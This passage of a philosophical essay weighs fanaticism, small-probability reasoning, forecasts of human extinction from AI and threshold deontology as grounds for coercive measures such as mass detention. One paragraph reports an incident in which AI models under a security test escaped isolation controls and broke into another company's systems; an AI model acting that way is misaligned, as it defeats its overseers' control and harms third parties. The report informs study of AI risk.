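Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argued that recklessness is still the least bad choice. In his test case, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain with bednets or fund research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admitted that his intuition favours the bednets, but he gave such intuitions little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cited, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

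Wilkinson's main argument is a dilemma for anyone who holds that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of people is never worth giving up 1,000 certain lives. If such a chance could be worth giving up one certain life, then multiplying both that life and the prize by a thousand reverses the verdict, although the two choices have the same structure. If the chance is not worth even one life, or the smallest fraction of a benefit, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson found both results more absurd than fanaticism.

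He added that anyone who rejects fanaticism may have to let remote events affect today's decisions. If additional value counts for less when the universe already contains a lot of it, the right policy choice, including whether to order a detention, could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

These are strong arguments about which prospect is better, but Beckstead and Thomas said they were not committed to the view that one should always choose the best prospect. A minister who accepted all of Wilkinson's paper would still need premise 5, about rights giving way, to justify detaining anyone.

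Bottomley and Williamson (2024) continued the dispute in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, published in the same journal as Wilkinson's paper. In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) compared building an ethical theory to fitting a curve to data, and proposed allowing exceptions for extreme cases where the simple theory misses people's intuitions by too much. Most people probably think this way already, but the proposal gives an official no way to tell where the exceptions begin.

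### Rounding down and capping

Other critics of fanaticism have proposed definite rules. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended treating very small probabilities as zero, which he called "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. According to Wilkinson, Monton's reason was that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long run of similar gambles, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble until it is likely to succeed.

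Wilkinson replied that the fate of the world depends on countless people's decisions, so if everyone takes such gambles, some will eventually succeed. That is unlikely on Earth alone. If all eight billion people each took one independent gamble at odds of one in a trillion, the chance that even one succeeded would be 0.8%. He suggested that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but it would be unreasonable to expect someone in a detention camp to accept their detention on that basis.

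A rule for ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to state. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) described a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, from minus one up to some very large figure. If the top prize is $10 million, the average payout is about $5 million. But each possible payout has a probability of about one in 10 million, so a person who ignores anything less likely than one in a million would ignore every payout and treat the game as worthless.

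Public risks have the same structure. A 1% risk of a terrible pandemic is made up of many narrower risks, one for each pathogen, place and date. An official could dismiss each of these as too unlikely to matter, and so ignore the whole 1% risk.

Beckstead and Thomas described a better version, tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and very worst results of a gamble, up to a fixed total probability. It handles Pruss's game, because trimming a few prizes from each end leaves the average almost unchanged. But it still has the strange result that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, if it falls just below the cut-off, is no better than a chance of creating one life that is a trillionth of a percent more likely and falls just above. Kosonen (2024) also found, in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, that people who round small probabilities down to zero are vulnerable to a money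 pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off.

The main alternative, popular with economists, is to cap utility, so that larger prizes add less and less and the total never passes a limit. A mugger who has promised something near the limit then has almost nothing more to offer. But suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already close to the limit, and someone must choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Anyone with capped utility would choose the first, giving up a prize 10⁷⁰ times larger to avoid an even chance of one extra second of misery.

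Capping utility also faces a moral objection. Kosonen (2022) showed in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in people's lives, a cap can favour prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some. This is an awkward result for the more cautious theory in a dispute about sacrificing some people for others.

### Small chances and small changes

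Governments rarely face a literal Pascal's mugger. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticized how people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low odds with huge stakes. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) put the question in terms closer to public policy, asking whether people should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of disaster very slightly.

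Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, pointed out that this choice differs from Pascal's. Pascal gets nothing unless a very improbable story is true. When a government spends money on preventing pandemics, humanity has a fair chance of surviving with or without the policy, and the policy slightly raises that chance. Tarsney compared this to voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but the candidate's chance of winning is usually well above zero.

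Three quantities are easy to confuse here: the probability of the catastrophe, the change that a whole state's policy makes to it, and the change that one person makes. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% probability this century, well below the 10 to 20% that Bostrom reported as typical for all existential risks together. Suppose also that a state's policy removes one hundredth of that risk, and that a hundred million people have to comply. The second and third rows below depend on these invented figures:

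| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Probability of the catastrophe | 1 in 100 |
| Change made by the state's whole policy | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average change made by one person's compliance | 1 in a trillion |

Public safety policy routinely deals with probabilities of one in 10,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a policy with that chance of preventing it would save 800,000 people now alive in expectation, so the case for it doesn't depend on fanaticism or longtermism.

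The last row shows how the same policy can look Pascalian. One person's refusal to comply changes the risk by only one in a trillion. But the same is true of everyone else, and if they all refused for that reason the policy would collapse, just as a tax would if every taxpayer reasoned that one payment makes no difference. A legislature deciding whether to adopt the policy should therefore consider its total effect. The individual figure becomes relevant later, when an official considers raiding one more offender's home. Unless the raid deters other people, it reduces the risk by only one in a trillion.

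### Rules that leave policy untouched

The methods that deal with the mugger do surprisingly little to weaken the case for a policy of this kind. Tail discounting ignores small probabilities, but not small differences between larger ones. Tarsney showed that if a policy would slightly lower a 50% risk of extinction, someone who discounts tails will value it just as highly as someone who maximises expected value. That holds even if the reduction is only 10⁻²⁰.

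Capping utility may not help either. If the risk of extinction is low and the future will probably be very good, a sure benefit today will most likely go to a world that is already near the limit, where it adds little utility. Tarsney concluded that someone with capped utility would probably prefer a tiny cut in the risk to the sure benefit. By the same reasoning, a year in detention subtracts almost nothing from a world that will probably end up close to the limit, so a cap meant to restrain extreme calculations could make coercion easier to justify.

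*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reports that Kosonen, who has studied discounting at length, similarly concludes that people who round small probabilities down to zero should still be longtermists.

A stricter rule could ignore small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. Tarsney described one, and proved that any rule that always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in the odds must either produce circular preferences or break another principle that is very hard to deny. For example, suppose a regulator holds a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets, each paying 101 units, and will always accept a 1% chance of a large loss in exchange for a sure gain of one unit. The first decision raises 99 tickets to 102 and drops the other to 1. After the second, two tickets pay 2 and 98 pay 103. After a hundred such decisions, every ticket pays 100, so the regulator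 is certain to get less than the original 101.

Each unit might be the benefit of approving one more slightly dangerous technology. Tarsney linked the example to an argument by the philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson that small risks accumulate. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe on a million separate occasions has a 63% chance of suffering at least one catastrophe.

The size of the cut-off matters a great deal, though. A government that ignored only shifts in probability smaller than one in a trillion would need about a trillion decisions to complete the cycle, and no government makes that many. Tarsney allowed that such long cycles make the problem less severe, although he still thought it serious. It seems tolerable for a minister considering a detention plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, but it would not be for a regulator who proposed to ignore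 every risk below one in 10,000.

Tarsney advised people who dislike fanaticism to leave some of their preferences incomplete. They can then rationally take the long shot or refuse it, as long as their choices over time don't add up to a sure loss. On this view, the minister makes no mistake by refusing the plan, so an adviser would be wrong to say the minister must act, but could still argue that the minister may.

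### What the minister can still argue

Rejecting fanaticism does help the people whom a government might coerce, because it lets the minister turn away anyone whose case rests on a fantastic story, however many lives are at stake in it. If the minister also declines to act on minute changes in the odds, by accepting very long preference cycles or incomplete preferences, he can reject plans that would change the odds by only one in a trillion, or by Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰. Crary's charge that a fractional improvement in the odds of survival would justify almost any means then applies only to people who think they must act on such small improvements. Some longtermists do think this, and Wilkinson's arguments show that they aren't necessarily confused.

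Critics can't call the policy that lowers a risk from 1% to 0.99% a Pascalian gamble. It would save an expected 800,000 present lives, or 80 million years of life at a century each. On the earlier assumption about detention, that would offset locking up a hundred million people for more than nine months. Critics can still object that the detainees have rights, that a milder measure would do, or that nobody could know the policy's effect to within one part in 10,000.

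Astronomical stakes then raise the limit on how harsh the policy may be. If only people alive today count, the calculation justifies at most roughly nine months of detention. If 10¹⁶ future lives also count, the same one-in-10,000 reduction in risk is worth a trillion lives, enough to outweigh detaining each of the hundred million people for a million years. An opponent of fanaticism cannot dismiss any probability in this calculation as too small.

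Officials also have some freedom to decide what counts as one measure. Ten thousand raids might each change the risk by a negligible amount, but a ministry can present them as a single programme whose total effect is not negligible, which can conceal useless raids among the useful ones. A rule against acting on negligible chances protects people from this only if someone outside the ministry can demand an estimate of how much each part of the programme changes the risk.

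## Forecasts of human extinction as grounds for policy

Demanding an estimate of how much a programme changes the risk is useful only if somebody can supply one, and any such estimate starts from the size of the risk. The 1% used so far was an illustration. Researchers' published forecasts of human extinction differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years, mostly about politics and economics. The others were specialists from universities, laboratories and think tanks. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams within their own group, and then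 debated the other group. Many spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Nobody will be around to reward a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore also asked people to predict the other participants' forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the overall medians for 2100, and Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute:

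| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts in the last two rows are about 30 AI specialists. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% risk of extinction amounts to an expected 30 million deaths, and a 3% risk to 240 million. Even the sceptical group's estimate therefore implies a serious public danger.

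In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that months of argument did little to change either side's views. They suggested that people look for evidence confirming their views when the answer is too far off to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

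The choice of experts probably mattered too. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out. The wording of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds instead of percentages gave estimates about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested for it.

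*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless treated the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while warning that its forecasts might be wrong. By 2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers, and the institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

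Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction, so the results don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

The surprise about AI is still some reason to raise the estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked how high the risk of extinction would be if AI that could cheaply replace human labour arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose to 1%, from 0.225% for extinction by AI, and the experts' rose to 6%, from 2%. Someone who trusts the superforecasters but now expects such AI within a few decades should therefore put the risk closer to 1%. The experts' median is still six times higher, so most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do rather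 than when it will arrive.

### Ten per cent within a decade

The best-known recent estimates are higher and were published with less of the reasoning behind them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. The AI experts in the tournament had put the risk at 1.1% by 2050. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

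Hubinger gave his own judgement, not the output of a model. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that Coxon had spoken out partly because of an incident that July, in which OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, regarded such cases as security failures that better practices might prevent. These incidents are evidence that AI companies can lose control of their systems, but there is no known method for using that evidence to show that the probability of extinction is 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

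It is unclear whether Hubinger's 10% forecast assumes new safeguards. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, wrote that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". Axios and Hall did not report that condition. Lawmakers need to know whether it applies, because a forecast that assumes new safeguards measures the risk that would remain after they act.

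Other prominent figures are hard to combine with Hubinger's:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. In September 2026 he called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.
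- In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The question assumed that AI would come to outperform people at every task.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the survey, and similar figures from Amodei, in support of a worldwide halt. But these numbers refer to different outcomes, periods and conditions, so their average would not be a forecast of any particular outcome. Axios noted that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

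The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI into steps, which makes his reasoning easier to examine. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically and, if so, an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to use it. Given both, he gave a 40% chance that a safe version will be much harder to build than one that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use. If all three hold, he gave a 65% chance that some such power-seeking system causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%, and further steps lower his estimate of existential catastrophe to 5%.

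Readers can dispute each step, but small disagreements compound into a large difference in the result. Raising each of the four figures by ten percentage points gives a result of 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%.

Sebastian Benthall, who studies complex systems of AI agents and institutions, raised a different difficulty in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), which is that expertise in AI covers only part of the question. If AI kills everyone by helping someone make a virus, the risk depends on facts about viruses and public health that AI researchers have not established.

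### Too unreliable to restrict liberty

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on forecasts of extinction. They said that a government that limits people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and that a forecaster's word is not an explanation. They also considered the main ways a forecaster could justify a probability.

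An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent machine. A tested theory could make up for the lack of a reference class, as it does for asteroids, where scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics.

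A good track record on elections can't rule out that a forecaster's 1% estimate for human extinction should be one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters, one who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overestimates every danger less likely than that, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

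Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that estimates of extinction risk from AI are biased upwards, since people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts. Forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor placed the burden of proof on whoever cites a high estimate to justify restricting freedom. They wanted governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

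One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader thought policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, and it leaves Narayanan and Kapoor with a claim about who bears the burden of proof, but no reason to think the danger is small.

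Policymakers need to know what difference a measure would make, and they can't work this out from an overall probability of doom. Companies already try to make their AI controllable because customers want it to work, so a forecaster would have to estimate what companies would have done without the new law. Published estimates rarely specify this.

### When the calculation is wrong

A bad forecast doesn't make the world safer. In a 2010 paper about risks such as particle accelerators, *Probing the Improbable*, the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and their colleague Anders Sandberg examined what happens when a reassuring calculation might contain a mistake. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

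P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that when an argument is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the risk the physicists calculated.

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2030 was one in a million (0.0001%), and a person would need great confidence in their reasoning to justify a number that low. But allowing for error can also reduce a high estimate. If the argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 1% if it isn't, the combined estimate is 5.5%.

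Nobody can calculate the chance of an unknown flaw, so the correction for it is partly a guess. The correction is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but it does not help a government that has to show its detention plan would remove a hundredth of the risk, because the argument for the plan may be flawed too.

### Why a higher risk can make the future worth less

Even if the pessimists are right that the risk of extinction is very high, that may not strengthen the case for drastic action, as the philosopher David Thorstad showed in *High risk, low reward*.

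Let each century of human life have value v, and let humanity face the same extinction risk r in every century. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity gets through this century, it will have the century's value, v, plus the expected value of everything after it, V. Together these come to v/r. Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

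(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving it for this century is worth the same whether r is high or low. At 20% a century, survival is worth five centuries, and halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving, for a gain of half a century's value. At 2%, survival is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, so the gain is the same. A policy that affects only this century's risk can at most remove all of it (f = 1), so it can't be worth more than v, the value of one century.

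The detention policy described earlier reduced a 1% risk of extinction to 0.99%. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that reduction outweighed detaining each of a hundred million people for a million years. Suppose instead that every century has a 1% risk and contains eight billion people who each live about a hundred years. Reducing this century's risk to 0.99% then gains 80 million lives, which would offset detaining each of the hundred million people for 80 years. If the risk is 20% a century, the same reduction of 0.01 percentage points gains only four million lives, which would offset four years of detention per person.

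Four years of mass detention is still appalling, so the model doesn't protect anyone's rights. But it shows that a defender of coercion can't multiply a high extinction risk by a vast future without explaining how humanity would survive long enough to reach it.

Thorstad also tested more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that distance, the same cut is worth four and a half times as much as the present century. In the original model, even making that cut in every century adds only five ninths of a century's value, because a risk of 18% per century is still high enough to end humanity fairly soon.

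### A short time of perils

The astronomical value returns if the danger is temporary. Many pessimists believe humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Let the period last T centuries, including this one, and let the risk afterwards be s per century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᵀ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

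The first part is never more than one century's value. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future beyond them. Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, in centuries of value, show how much depends on T and s:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
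|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For humanity to be likely to survive the whole billion years in Bostrom's calculation, the risk of extinction per century would have to fall from 20% to well below one in ten million. The risk would have to drop by a factor of more than two million, and soon.

Thorstad doubted the usual reasons for expecting extinction risk to fall sharply. Humanity may become wiser, but he found little explanation of how wisdom would reduce the risk that much. Uniting the world's large countries would multiply the number of people each government cared about by at most twenty. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as some economic models predict, but those models treat consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technologies. Colonies on Mars would help against asteroids, but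 probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

A defender of the astronomical argument doesn't need to be sure that the perils will end. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that they end after two centuries, with the risk then falling to one in ten million per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk would still be worth about 1,600 centuries. A 1% chance is too large to count as Pascal's mugging, so Thorstad's model undermines the argument only for people who think such a future is extremely unlikely, or who demand better evidence before coercing anyone.

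Thorstad also set aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every threat. This is an awkward way for a defender of coercion to rescue the argument, because an entity able to keep the risk near zero for millions of years might also be the permanent tyranny that a follower of maxipok should fear.

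### Not knowing the sign

All these calculations assume that the measure lowers the risk. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined that assumption in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Almost any action has unpredictable effects; even helping a stranger across the road may change whom they meet and which children are born. If nothing suggests that those effects are more likely to be good than bad, the person helping can reasonably ignore them. Greaves used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no principled way to weigh them.

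Asteroid defence could increase the risk it is meant to reduce, because a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad noted that some leading pessimists oppose developing the technology because they think its military and mining uses would create more danger than it removes. Coercion often has similar effects. A crackdown may stop a dangerous project, or it may drive the researchers into secrecy and give the police new powers that a worse government will inherit.

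Suppose a crackdown will either lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. If the chance that it helps is 55%, it lowers expected risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth a trillion lives on the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives at stake. If the chance is 45%, the expected loss is a trillion lives. An official who can't say whether the chance is 45% or 55% therefore can't tell whether the policy is among the best or worst things a government could do.

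In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that a reasonable person might keep the whole range of probabilities instead of picking one. On a rule he considered plausible, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. That rule would permit the crackdown, which does better than inaction at 55%, but would not require it. Cluelessness therefore defeats the claim that the government must coerce people to save the future. A critic who claims that the government must not coerce them needs a further argument, such as one based on the rights of those affected or on a rule about evidence.

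### A higher standard for coercion than for spending

Detaining people because of a mistaken forecast of extinction does more serious harm than funding research because of it, since the public loses only some money on the research, while the government can't give detainees back the years. Courts make a similar distinction when they require more proof to imprison someone than to settle a dispute over a debt. Research grants also involve some coercion, because compulsory taxes fund them, but a tax spreads the cost of an error across millions of people and takes only part of what each of them has.

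A stricter standard of evidence for coercive measures guards against forecasting errors that tend to favour coercion. The people who want new powers often choose which forecasts to cite, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to correct them. The famine forecasts behind compulsory population control in the 1970s are a precedent. A consequentialist might answer that expected value already allows for the harm of coercion. Prison does more harm than a small tax, so it needs a larger benefit to justify it, and a separate standard of evidence would count the harm twice. This would be a good answer if the probabilities were trustworthy, but multiplying the official probability by the harm does not guard against errors in that probability.

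One workable rule would require a coercive measure to do more good than harm by the estimates of both its supporters and informed people who think the risk is low. For example, a policy might remove a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI this century. If the AI experts' estimate of 3% is right, and we count only the people alive now, the policy saves an expected 2.4 million lives, enough to offset detaining 100 million people for 2.4 years each. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the benefit would offset less than four months of detention each. The median estimate among the sixteen superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers was 0.088%, which lowers the limit to less than four weeks. The policy's supporters would still have to show that it removes a hundredth of the risk.

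Defenders of early action reply that waiting for certainty is also a choice, and may be a fatal one. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, acknowledging that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. But a higher standard need not mean certainty, and the expected harm from waiting depends on the same disputed forecasts. If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over the decade, delaying this policy by a year adds about 800,000 expected deaths. On the superforecasters' figure of 0.03% by 2050, the same delay adds fewer than a thousand.

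In the meantime, a government can also fund safety research, pay for outside tests of AI systems or require companies to report dangerous failures. These measures could produce better evidence about whether harsher ones are necessary, but they may not be enough if the danger is close. The tournament's next set of questions comes due in 2030, and a government that waited for the answers would run a risk of about 4% on Hubinger's figure and almost none on the superforecasters'.

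## Locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter

In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, nobody would need a forecast of catastrophe to justify coercion once cities had begun to be destroyed. After a few great cities had been destroyed, he expected "strong public support" for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, if that would prevent another attack. He also described how a state without universal surveillance might lock up anyone who, on some set of unreliable indicators, had more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city, which would produce about the same ratio.

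Bostrom was predicting what frightened people would accept, not recommending it. But there is also an argument for the policy. Suppose each plotter would otherwise kill a million people. Releasing someone with a 1% chance of being a plotter then leads to 10,000 expected deaths, so a state that sets its threshold for jailing people at 1% treats jailing one innocent person as about as bad as 10,000 deaths. An official who thought a long sentence no worse than a single death would jail anyone whose chance was above one in a million. Bostrom thought roughly that share of all people would use such a weapon, so this official would have a case for jailing citizens at random. The hundred-to-one policy protects innocent people more than that, and a believer in rights has to explain what is still wrong with it.

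### Constraints and catastrophes

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) treated rights as side constraints that hold even when violating one would reduce the total number of violations. On his view, killing one innocent person would be wrong even if it were the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others.

His reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, was that people are separate. Someone may sensibly endure a painful operation for better health, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Society is not a larger person who can make that trade. When a state jails an innocent man to protect a city, he loses his freedom and other people gain.

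Critics find this paradoxical, since anyone who thinks rights violations are bad should presumably prefer one violation to three. Building on work by the philosopher Frances Kamm, Burri (2015) replied in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* that rights not only shield people from interference but also express each person's authority over their own body, mind and plans. On this view, a morality that allowed killing one person to save five would deny that authority to all six.

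In a footnote, Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". The philosopher Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, quotes a later remark in which Nozick said he had imagined an abrupt change, like the sudden jumps that mathematicians study in catastrophe theory.

### Setting a threshold

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, took up that question in a 1989 article on torture. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, summarised his view: nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough people are at risk, the torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. This is threshold deontology, and it amounts to a simple rule:

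a rights violation is permissible only if H > T

Moderate deontology permits breaking a moral rule when doing so averts enough harm to reach a threshold. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes two views of how high that threshold should be. Thomas Nagel suggested that preventing fifty deaths would be enough to override the ban on killing one innocent person. Moore thought the threshold for torture was so high that almost no real interrogator would reach it. He compared the rule to a dam, behind which water can rise for a long time before any spills over.

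A fixed T, of a thousand lives for example, takes no account of how much the state does to people. A danger great enough to lift the constraint on jailing one person would also lift it on jailing a million, and after that only ordinary costs and benefits would limit the numbers. Many threshold deontologists therefore prefer a sliding scale, on which worse violations need more to justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of stepping on a snail, which takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. The simplest version is

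T = k × s × n

where n is the number of victims, s is the harm to each of them measured in lives, and k is the extra weight of doing harm compared with failing to prevent it. Nagel's figure makes k equal to 50. If each of the hundred innocent prisoners loses 40 years, or 0.4 of a life at a century each, T is 50 × 0.4 × 100, or 2,000 lives. A city of a million exceeds that five hundred times over. To rule out the policy by weight alone, one would have to hold that jailing an innocent person for 40 years is worse than letting 10,000 people die.

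Cook described two conditions that the philosopher Samantha Brennan added about whose losses may count. Each person who benefits must have some minimum at stake, so no number of headaches could justify a murder. At least one of them must also stand to lose as much as the victim. The residents of a threatened city easily meet both conditions.

The political theorist Michael Walzer reached a similar view from the ethics of war. He argued, with some hesitation, that Britain could justifiably bomb German civilians while a Nazi victory seemed close. He called this a "supreme emergency", which requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. In a later essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he said the danger must be nothing less than "communal death". Benbaji's *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency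 Exemption* notes that leaders who use the exemption still violate their victims' rights. Lund's *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011) defends the doctrine as tightly limited.

Thousands of people who could each destroy a city could together bring about the death of a country, though the loss of one city would not. Walzer's test might therefore permit Bostrom's jailings if attacks kept coming and nothing milder stopped them, but it would not permit them as a precaution against a weapon nobody has invented. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* also raises the diplomatic problem of whether a country's enemies could invoke the same exemption. If one state may set rights aside because it believes the future of humanity depends on its success, a rival with the same belief about itself may do so too.

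### Where to draw the line, and who can move it

Ellis doubted that anyone could say where the threshold T lies. He imagined terrorists who threaten to kill their hostages unless you murder somebody. Threshold deontologists think the murder is wrong if it saves one hostage and right if it saves 400, so it must become right at some number in between. But nothing seems to justify choosing 27 rather than 28. On their view, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, so there is no common scale for weighing it against the lives saved. Calling the boundary vague does not help, because "somewhere between 50 and 60" needs a justification as much as 57 does.

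Cook replied that threshold deontology tries to capture common moral judgement, so the threshold lies wherever people's considered judgements put it on average, and may differ between cultures. But if the loss of a few cities would turn the public in favour of the jailings, as Bostrom predicts, a threshold set by public opinion would fall just when innocent people most needed its protection. Ellis had already objected that a person must be able to judge the morality of their own group.

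*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) offers a different defence, that a single principle applies on both sides of the threshold, namely that the most stringent obligation takes priority. This makes thresholds seem less ad hoc, but it still doesn't provide a number for where the threshold lies.

Ellis's own solution was to treat moral requirements more like laws. A law's purpose sets a reasonable range, and legislators can choose an arbitrary point within it. This seems sensible for detention, because a state needs a definite rule that it can publish before the crisis. But it means giving up the idea that some acts are wrong by nature, which was the reason for having constraints.

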